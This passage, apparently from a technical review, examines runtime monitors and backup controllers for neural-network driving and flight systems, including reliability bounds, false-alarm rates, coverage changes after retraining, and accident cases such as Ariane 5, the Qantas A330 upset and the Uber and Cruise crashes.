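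Perfection is also hard to support by testing. A long run without failures fits a perfect channel, but it fits one with a very small failure rate just as well. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means that the channel's failure probability is below some tiny number ε. If p_B is now the chance that B falls short of this, the bound becomes

ε(1 − p_B) + p_A p_B

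They give the example of a reactor that makes about two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years. A channel with an ε of 10⁻⁴ then has a 99% chance of never failing in that time. Cars would need a far smaller ε. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year for 15 years, and each needs its lidar brake once every 10,000 hours, the brakes will face 600,000 demands. A 99% chance of no failures would then require an ε of less than 2 × 10⁻⁸.

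### When the monitor and the network share a sensor

Littlewood and Rushby extend the result to a monitor that watches a continuously operating channel, which is closer to the designs for cars and aircraft. Dangerous failures that the monitor misses then occur at a rate of at most

M1 + F_A × P_B1

F_A is the rate at which the operating channel fails dangerously, and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting such failures. M1 is the rate of dangerous failures caused by anything the channel and monitor share, such as a sensor. F_A and P_B1 exclude these shared failures.

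Suppose a network heads for an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, so F_A is 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the chance that the monitor is imperfect is 10⁻³. Their product is 10⁻⁷ per hour. But the network and the monitor use the same lidar, which fails to register an obstacle in the car's path once in 100,000 hours, so M1 is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

| Design | M1 | F_A × P_B1 | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared lidar | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
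| Shared lidar, better-verified monitor (P_B1 = 10⁻⁵) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Separate sensors, original monitor | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Making the monitor 100 times less likely to be imperfect improves the bound by about 1%. If separate sensors cut the rate of shared failures to 10⁻⁸ per hour, they improve the bound by a factor of about 90.

A separate lidar does not fully solve the problem. A monitor may be perfect at braking whenever its lidar measures a short gap, but engineers care about whether there is an obstacle. Littlewood and Rushby treat the match between the measured property and the real event as a matter of reliability rather than perfection, because it varies from one demand to the next. The match may be excellent for a dry concrete wall and poor for the pedestrian in the wet black coat. The calculation must then account for dependence between the channels again,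 because of their sensors rather than their code.

The Sizewell B argument carries over to cars only partly, because engineers can verify a short braking program almost as thoroughly as a hardwired trip circuit, but they cannot claim that its perception of the road is perfect.

A claim that the monitor never intervenes needlessly needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if a needless intervention is dangerous, the probability of imperfection may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely intervene by mistake.

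### What cheaper formal proofs would add

A formal proof shows that a program satisfies a specification on every input the proof covers. It is some of the best evidence for a possibly perfect channel, but it used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

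A separate program checks each step of the proofs, so it matters little that a language model wrote them. Engineers still have to trust the checker and understand exactly what the theorem states. Proofs that take less work to produce should therefore lower P_B1 for many monitors that were previously impractical to verify.

How much a proof contributes to safety depends on the property it covers. One of the Anthropic results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A braking program could have a proof like that and still brake too late. To support a claim of perfection, the proof would have to cover the safety property itself, for example that the program always commands full braking when the measured gap is shorter than the stopping distance.

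Even that proof shows only that the program satisfies its specification, which may itself be flawed. Littlewood and Rushby therefore distinguish "has a valid proof" from "is perfect". In the shared-lidar example, a proof that reduced P_B1 to zero would still leave the bound at 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Proofs that take little effort may be more useful for less simple backups. Littlewood and Rushby think a claim of perfection is most plausible for a channel that is very simple, formally verified or, preferably, both. If verification takes little effort, engineers could try to make the claim for a backup that both brakes and steers to the roadside. That backup would need a longer specification, though, and each additional rule is another chance for its writers to leave something out.

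### Causes that dissimilar code leaves in place

Two channels can have different programmers, languages and processors and still depend on the same things. The examples below are hypothetical, but several of these kinds of shared fault have contributed to real accidents.

| Shared cause | How it could defeat both channels | What would reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Mud covers the lidar that both channels use | A separate sensor for each channel, mounted elsewhere |
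| Maps | Both channels trust an old map that shows a closed lane as open | A monitor that relies on live measurements |
| Requirements | The specification covers objects standing on the road but not a cable hanging across it | Safety properties derived separately from the network's requirements |
| Training labels | The labelling rules leave out people in wheelchairs, so two networks learn to ignore them | Separate labelling rules and teams, or a channel that needs no labels |
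| Weather | Heavy spray hides a lorry from the camera and scatters the lidar's light | Sensors that use different physics, and limits on when the car may drive |
| Power | A voltage drop resets both computers | Separate supplies |

The dependent-failure analysis that ISO 26262 requires can easily find a shared power supply, because the supply appears on a wiring diagram. Shared errors in labels and requirements are harder to trace. Two companies may buy their labelled images from the same supplier, or write different labelling rules with the same omission because both teams thought of a pedestrian as someone on foot.

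Littlewood and Rushby recommend that the monitor check properties taken directly from the system's safety case, the structured argument that the whole machine is safe, rather than whether the operating channel follows its own specification. Critical software usually follows its specification, and the faults that remain are often in the specification itself. In a car, the monitor would check that there is always room to stop, instead of checking that the network has correctly handled every object on its list.

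## How often does the monitor switch wrongly, and does retraining the network change that?

A monitor must decide many times a second whether to leave the network in control, and it can decide wrongly even if it has its own sensors and a proven program. It can miss a necessary intervention, make a needless one, or intervene too late, after the machine has left the recoverable region. It can also switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers.

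A few bad measurements can delay the switch to the backup. Nigam and Talcott rank a car's states by how much monitor error the car can tolerate. In their example, the monitor can misjudge the risk on two checks in a row at the safest level, on one check at the next, and on none at the level below that. If the monitor checks only a quarter as often, the car can drop a level unnoticed, and the backup may start too late.

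Engineers can reduce missed and late interventions by making the monitor switch earlier, but it will then make more needless switches. Mehmood and colleagues treat avoiding needless switches as a separate requirement, and call a design transparent if a good enough network keeps control.

### Why most alarms are false when hazards are rare

Suppose a monitor checks the car ten times a second and raises a false alarm on one check in a million. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it intervenes needlessly about every 28 hours. If the network creates a real hazard once in 10,000 hours, there are 360 needless interventions for each useful one, even if the monitor detects every hazard.

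If the monitor raised more than one false alarm per 360 million checks, its needless interventions would outnumber its useful ones. Showing at 95% confidence that it stays within that limit would take about 30,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

This calculation assumes that errors in successive checks are independent. Real false alarms tend to come in bursts, because a plastic bag that triggers one check is still there a tenth of a second later. Ten false alarms in a row cause one intervention, so needless braking may be rarer than the calculation suggests. But bursts also weaken the common remedy of acting only after several consecutive alarms. Three independent errors in a row would almost never happen, but a bag that stays in view for a second triggers all three alarms. Waiting for three alarms also delays every useful intervention by two checks, during which a car at 20 metres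 per second travels 4 metres.

In the example, a ten-hour trip has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. A designer can instead set a limit on that chance for the whole trip. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps the chance of any false alarm below a chosen limit over all its checks. The monitor tests whether a quantity falls on average, as it should if the system is behaving as its designers proved. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and the evidence for the monitor's accuracy in other respects comes from experiments.

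*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* instead bounds the probability of a missed alarm. The bound is the sum of three terms: the risk level the designer chose, a term that shrinks as the number of calibration examples grows, and a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how far real faults differ from those examples. With a risk level of 10% and 99 examples, the bound is 11% if the distance is 0 and 41% if it is 0.3. Engineers cannot know this distance for faults that nobody has seen yet.

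### Checking physical conditions or judging the input

Some monitors, like the lidar brake, check physical conditions. Engineers can analyse their errors, which come from sources like sensor noise or a wrong braking rate. But these checks are crude. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a car may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser cannot tell the two apart, so the monitor has to stop the car for both.

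Other monitors check the network's perception. Many test whether an input is unlike the training data, because networks tend to do worse on such inputs. These monitors need no model of how the car moves, and they can respond to a degraded image before the car gets close to anything.

A network can still classify an unfamiliar image correctly. It may recognise a pedestrian in a kind of fog that was absent from its training data, in which case rejecting its output is unnecessary. It can also fail on ordinary images. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best classifier still got about 9% of the test images in the standard ImageNet collection wrong, although researchers assume that those images resemble the training images. The survey reports that most detectors of unfamiliar inputs have many false positives and false negatives when researchers score them against the network's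 actual errors.

### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for comparing monitors. In their simplest form, a tester runs labelled images through the network and the monitor, and counts three shares of the total:

- **Safety gain** is the share of images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its output.
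- **Residual hazard** is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its output.
- **Availability cost** is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects its output anyway.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's own error rate.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They built three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the normal range for an approach. The second compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third compares values inside the network with those it produced when it detected runways correctly.

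The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
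| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the network's errors but rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The model-behaviour monitor was the most selective, catching a fifth of the errors while rejecting about a tenth of the images. Some rejections are deliberate even when the network is right, because the operating-conditions monitor is supposed to reject any image from outside the normal approach.

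The researchers then added fog, blur, noise and excessive brightness to the images. At the mildest level of noise, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images, and the network was right on about two-thirds of them. With moderate "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. Dario and colleagues think a high rejection rate is acceptable for rare corruptions, but they conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

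### A good score per image can hide a bad machine

Guerin and colleagues tested a pedestrian-braking system in the CARLA driving simulator, in 53 runs that included various camera-image faults. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether objects appeared too suddenly. It caught about three-quarters of the network's errors when scored image by image, with an availability loss of only 6.5%.

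The same monitor prevented half of the accidents but reduced driving time by 80% when scored by what happened to the car. Each run had 220 frames, so an availability cost of 6.5% means about 14 needless alarms per run on average. The first alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

A needless intervention can also be dangerous. In another of their tests, a drone that had lost its position had to choose a place for an emergency landing, and a monitor rejected candidate sites that looked unsafe. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when sites were scored separately, but only about a third when the score was based on where the drone would end up. If the monitor rejected every good site, the drone had to open its parachute wherever it was, possibly over a road.

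Guerin and colleagues stress that all three measures apply only to a particular network in a particular operating domain, and retraining produces a different network.

### The case for measuring each factor separately

Developers would like to avoid testing the whole machine again after every update. A common argument for doing so uses the formula

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

The lidar-brake calculation at the start relied on the same idea, with a coverage of 99.99%. Engineers could measure coverage once, in staged tests, and then measure only the hazard rate of each new network.

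Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli call this solution "illusory" in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). The formula is correct if both numbers describe the same network. But coverage is an average over different kinds of hazard, and the network determines how often each kind arises.

Suppose the monitor and backup resolve 95% of hazards involving a stopped vehicle but only 20% of those in which another car cuts in. The table shows hazards and accidents per million kilometres for an old network and two possible retrained ones.

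| Network | Stopped vehicles | Cars cutting in | Coverage | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | 10 | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| Retrained, version A | 10 | 10 | 57.5% | 8.5 |
| Retrained, version B | 10 | 20 | 45% | 16.5 |

Version A makes the car safer, but by much less than an engineer would expect from the old coverage figure of 87.5%, which would give 2.5 accidents. Version B creates 70% fewer hazards than the old network, yet the car has 32% more accidents. This can happen only if at least one kind of hazard becomes more frequent or harder to resolve, which is possible even when the total hazard rate falls.

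### An experiment with five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in CARLA. A single network, trained by trial and error, drove the car. The monitor was conventional code that used its own lidar. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and triggered emergency braking if the car was running out of room to stop.

The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four traffic conditions and four random seeds. The default traffic was 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The other three conditions doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

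Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the run with the monitor attached, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and changed the rest of the run. They defined coverage as the share of the network's crashes that the monitor prevented.

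| Training stage | Default traffic: crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | Twice the vehicles: crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
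| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

In default traffic, the network's own crash rate fell by more than two-thirds between the first stage and the last. Coverage also fell, from 0.76 to 0.57, even though the monitor's code had not changed. The network had learned to handle many of the situations where the monitor used to help, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent.

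With twice the vehicles, the stage 5 network crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 network when driving alone, but 18% more often with the same monitor attached. Averaged over all four traffic conditions, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 per kilometre at stage 2 to 0.174 at stage 5. Predicting the stage 5 rate from the stage 2 coverage figures would have given 0.107, an underestimate of 39%.

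The monitor still helped every version of the network, and the car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. But it is dangerous to assume that every update to the network makes the car safer.

### How far the result reaches

The 18% figure is less certain than the drop in coverage. Each run ended at its first crash, so each rate in the table is based on at most 600 crashes. By a rough calculation that treats the crashes as independent, chance could explain an 18% rise at one traffic level but is unlikely to explain a fall in coverage from 0.75 to 0.60. However, the car did worse with the stage-5 network than with the stage-2 network in all four traffic conditions, by 4% to 18%, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

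Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can happen. They do not claim that it is common or that their numbers apply to real cars. Their simulated car was immature and crashed every few kilometres even with the monitor. They followed only one course of training and recommend repeating it to find out how often coverage falls. There appears to be no published replication.

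The set-up also left out accidents that the monitor might cause. The monitor raised false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, counting any alert before the last two seconds as false. At ten steps a second, even 0.5% means a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. In heavier vehicle traffic, the false-alarm rate roughly doubled between the first and last stages. A real car that braked so often would be unusable, and a less sensitive monitor would probably have had lower coverage. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that training might also do harm by teaching the network bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that trigger risky emergency braking by the monitor.

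None of this contradicts the Simplex proof. The experiment measured average coverage, while the proof covers every command any network could give, as long as its assumptions hold. If a car is approaching a stationary wall that the lidar detects, a correct monitor stops it in time whichever network is driving. Retraining can change how often the car ends up in situations that violate the proof's assumptions, such as being close behind a vehicle that swerves to reveal another one.

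*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) seeks a similar guarantee for machines that cannot observe their full state. It aims to limit risk for every permitted learned component, not just one tested version, so the limit would still hold after retraining. However, this approach assumes that the design-time safety argument fails with no more than a stated probability, whichever component is in control. Engineers would have to justify that assumption even for networks that have not yet been trained.

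### Retraining on the monitor's interventions

Developers may retrain a network using the cases where the monitor stepped in. Neural Simplex does this while the backup is in control. The microgrid study, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, shows that it can work. The researchers retrained the network after an attack and then restarted it from the states that had previously caused violations. Some of those states still caused violations when the backup had been in control for only 42 or 56 time steps, but none did when it had been in control for 78 or more. The retrained network also performed slightly better from ordinary starting states.

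However, this kind of retraining uses only hazards that the monitor detected. If it succeeds, the remaining hazards will be mostly ones the monitor misses, so the monitor's coverage will fall even as the machine gets safer. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training on the monitor's alerts would make the drop in coverage worse. Phan and colleagues leave it to later work to establish a statistical bound on how much the retraining improves a network.

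### Do networks come to depend on a safety filter?

Another practice is to keep a filter or backup active throughout training, so that a robot learning by trial and error does not damage itself. The network may then learn to rely on that protection. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They tried several ways of intervening during training, with ten random seeds for each configuration, and tested each agent 100 times with the protection on and off.

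The table gives average success rates for one learning algorithm, with a Simplex-style backup active during training. Some agents lost a little reward, the score that training maximises, each time the backup intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with backup | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
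| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent on the backup. Even when only the random seed differed, some agents depended on it and others did not. Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely. Agents trained without protection, but with a penalty for breaking safety limits, were the most consistent when they later had to work alone.

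*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) analyses one cause, action aliasing, in which a filter turns many different unsafe commands into the same safe one. For example, if an agent steers towards a wall, the filter may substitute the same safe command whether the agent steered hard or only slightly. The agent then receives the same reward in both cases, so the reward doesn't teach it to prefer the milder command.

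*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that simulated robots trained with a filter and a standard algorithm collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. The researchers attribute this to action aliasing and a gap in the training data. The filter had kept the robots away from near-collisions, so they had never learned how to get out of one.

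Their remedy is to train only on the commands that the robots actually carried out, and to add artificial near-collisions labelled with the filter's response. Without a filter, robots that sensed only their surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, though at 95% confidence the true collision rate could still be as high as one in 600. Robots that observed the whole scene did worse, colliding in up to 8.3% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

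*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reasonably argues that dependence on the filter does no harm if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained inside a perfect filter eventually learns the best possible safe behaviour, provided the filter never intervenes more than necessary.

Recent experiments also support training the agent with the filter that will be used in service. In *FAITH* (2026), performance fell and safety got slightly worse when the agent did not learn from the filter's effects. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and service as critical, because the agent then learns to avoid needless interventions.

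The reply is sound if the filter is perfect. If the filter can fail, the network's dependence on it removes a layer of protection. Suppose the filter fails in one episode in 1,000, independently of what the network does. A network that would collide in 98% of episodes without the filter would then collide about once in 1,000 episodes, and one that would collide in 1% would do so about once in 100,000. A test of a few hundred episodes with the filter on would probably show no collisions for either network, and telling them apart would take a few thousand.

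A dependent network can also leave most of the control to the conventional controller. In one variant tested in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the pendulum stayed upright, but the protection layer overrode the network on 80.6% of steps.

### What to test again after an update

The monitor may need rebuilding when the network changes. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) train a monitor for a road-sign classifier by adding haze and blur to images and recording how much the classifier's accuracy drops. The car drives normally if the monitor predicts an accuracy above 70%, slows down between 40% and 70%, and stops driving autonomously below 40%. These predictions are specific to that classifier, so the researchers' process includes recreating the monitor and updating the safety case after retraining. The same applies to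 any monitor that reads values inside the network. A lidar monitor that checks distances can keep its code, though Terrosi and colleagues showed that its coverage may still change.

The monitor can also switch wrongly when the vehicle changes. With a fixed braking force, stopping distance grows in proportion to mass. A 1,500-kilogram car that needs 33 metres to stop needs 40 with another 300 kilograms on board, so a monitor still set for 33 will switch too late. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) links the monitor's parameters to the vehicle's engineering models, so that a known change in mass or braking force updates the parameters automatically.

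Once the monitor is correct again, Stolz and colleagues check how the network behaves with it, including how often the monitor intervenes. They retrain the network if the results fall below set thresholds. The intervention rate is easy to measure, but it may fall either because the network creates fewer hazards or because the monitor misses more of them.

| What changed | What can carry over | What needs new evidence |
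|---|---|---|
| The network | The proof of the backup and switching rule, where its assumptions still hold | Rate and kinds of hazard, coverage, needless interventions, and the accident rate of the whole machine |
| The machine's mass, brakes or tyres | The method for calculating the switching threshold | The threshold itself, the backup's performance, and the network's behaviour with the new threshold |
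| The monitor or its threshold | Tests of the network by itself | Coverage, needless interventions, and the behaviour of any network trained with the old monitor |

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to quantitatively assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network. This testing is expensive, and no developer can repeat hundreds of millions of hours of driving for every update.

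Recording coverage separately for each kind of hazard would reduce the work. In the earlier illustration, an engineer who knew that coverage was 95% for stopped vehicles and 20% for cars cutting in could have predicted version B's 16.5 accidents by counting its hazards of each kind. This works only if hazards of each kind stay about as hard to resolve as before. If the new network follows other cars more closely, the 20% figure may no longer apply, so the staged tests have to include situations that the new network creates.

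## What do accidents show about shared faults and harmful fallbacks?

Accident investigations describe failures that engineers did not think to include in staged tests. The four older cases in this section, a rocket and three Airbus airliners, involved no learned components, but they are relevant because the parts that failed were backups, monitors and switching rules, which a machine with a neural network also needs. The three recent cases involve self-driving cars, which use machine learning to interpret their surroundings.

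### Backups that shared the fault

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut down after any software error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed one 72-millisecond cycle later. The main computer had no working unit to switch to and treated the active unit's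 error report as flight data. It swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke apart.

The routine served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running because Ariane 4's engineers had wanted to be able to restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989.

Shutting down a unit is sensible when a part breaks, because the other unit's hardware is probably fine, but it does not work for a software fault that both units contain. The board found that the whole programme had concentrated on random hardware failures, and that the shutdown rule had switched off two healthy units.

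Separately written backup software might have saved the rocket, since another team might have chosen a larger number format. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so a second team would not have known how large the number could get either. The full-flight simulations missed the fault because they used software stand-ins for the units. According to the board, feeding simulated Ariane 5 signals to a real unit on the ground would have exposed the fault.

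Airbus used much more varied backups in the A330's flight controls. Five computers share the work, and the secondary ones differ from the primary ones in hardware and software. Each computer has a command channel and a monitor channel with separate processors and power supplies, and different teams wrote the software for the two channels.

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 pitched down twice without warning near Learmonth in Western Australia. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigator, reports that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

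The aircraft had three units that supplied the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. One of them had started to send false spikes. The primary computers were supposed to filter these out as follows:

1. Normally, they used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2.
2. If either angle differed too much from the middle value of all three units, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
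3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the third unit.

A second spike happened to be present at step 3. Unit 1 reported 50.6 degrees and unit 2 reported 2.3, so the average was about 26 degrees. The computers responded as they would to an approaching stall and pushed the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

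Taking the middle of the three values, as the computers did for most other measurements, would have excluded the spike. The designers had good reason not to do this, because two of the three sensors are close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left. The method the designers chose guarded against that shared error but left the aircraft vulnerable to the spike.

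The two teams' software had the same weakness because both teams worked from the same specification. The ATSB found that the command and monitor channels disagreed only because they had sampled the data at slightly different moments. This disagreement removed the first computer from control of the elevators, which pitch the aircraft. Another primary computer, running the same algorithm, took over and pitched the aircraft down again less than three minutes after the first pitch-down. Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as evidence that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

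### Monitors that misread the situation

A monitor can do harm while working as specified. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, slowed too much while levelling off near West Palm Beach, Florida, and stalled. It rolled steeply left and right and lost more than 3,000 feet. During the upset, the pilots' main displays went blank for two or three seconds, "when the situation was at its gravest", as the first officer put it.

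NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the United States' transport accident investigator, explains why. The computers that ran the displays checked their data for implausible changes, and reset and tested themselves if the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second. An airliner rolling at that rate would be upside down in four and a half seconds, so in normal flight such a reading almost certainly means bad data. But flight 903 really was rolling that fast, which the check's design did not allow for, so the computers reset when the pilots most needed the displays.

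The pilots still had standby instruments, and the NTSB later attributed the upset to their handling of the aircraft. The blank displays made a dangerous situation worse but did not cause it.

Monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs to a neural network could make the same mistake in a real emergency. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor was probably the wrong solution on flight 903 and suggest alternatives such as adding checksums to the data. A checksum detects corrupted messages, even those with ordinary values, without rejecting intact messages that have extreme values.

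In February 2005, an Airbus A340 (G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines lost power. A few minutes later a second engine began to fail, but it recovered when the captain opened valves that let it draw fuel from other tanks. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam. Britain's air accident investigator, the AAIB, found in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) that more than 25 tonnes of fuel remained on board, but the fuel system had stopped moving it to the tanks that fed those two engines.

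Three protections should have dealt with this:

- **A second fuel computer.** Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that rated its own health higher was in charge. The computer in charge could no longer send commands or warnings, but it did not hand over, possibly because the other had rated itself even lower. On the rating scale, where 0 is best and 7 is worst, failed output circuits scored 4. A software error could give a working computer a 5 because of a spurious temperature-sensor fault.
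- **An integrity check.** A separate processor in each computer was supposed to cut off that computer's outputs if they did not match its own low-fuel calculation. A programming mistake in the installed software version had removed this ability.
- **An independent low-fuel signal.** Separate units detected low fuel in the tanks. The warning computer ignored their signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and its logic counted one of them as still working.

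Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers included the last rule to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had more data than the separate units. The rule made an otherwise independent signal depend on the computers it was meant to back up. The CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* lists a recommendation, made after the incident, that American rules require a low-fuel warning independent of the systems that control and measure the fuel.

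Littlewood and Rushby would also have the monitor check whether the fuel is in the right tanks. While the centre tank has fuel, the system should start refilling the tank for engine 1 when that tank drops below 17,200 kilograms. Each engine burned about 2,400 kilograms per hour on average, so without refilling, the tank would take nearly seven hours to fall from there to 1,000 kilograms, the normal level for a low-fuel warning. A monitor that checked the distribution could have warned the pilots hours earlier. A false alarm would have required little more than a check of the fuel system.

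### A backup that was switched off

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
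| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car detected the woman early enough to stop. But each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions. Without them it could not work out that she was crossing the road, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane. A backup that tracked solid shapes without classifying them would not have had this problem.

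Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about sudden braking, since its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the previous year and a half, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. During the delay, the system held back from braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her.

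After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision within its limits, which included a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. It was too late to prevent the collision within those limits, so the system did not brake hard. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from then, after 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take effect, it would have hit her at about 12 metres per second instead of 17.

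The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 of the simulations, this slowed the car enough for her to get out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour (4.5 metres per second). Uber's own software detected the emergency only 0.2 seconds after Volvo's system would have braked.

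That left the operator as the only backup. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and looked down for most of the last six seconds. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. After the crash it brought back the second operator, and changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake fully even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

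The NTSB's findings about the software mostly concern rules for tracking, waiting and braking. A better classifier might have prevented this crash, but the same rules could have caused another the next time the classifier made a mistake.

### When pulling over or stopping does harm

Whereas the Uber car did too little in an emergency, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did too much on 2 October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

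Investigators hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it was supposed to clear the lane after a side impact. Pulling over after a minor crash is often sensible because another vehicle may hit a car that stays in traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is under or in front of the car. Cruise recalled its cars to change how they responded after a collision.

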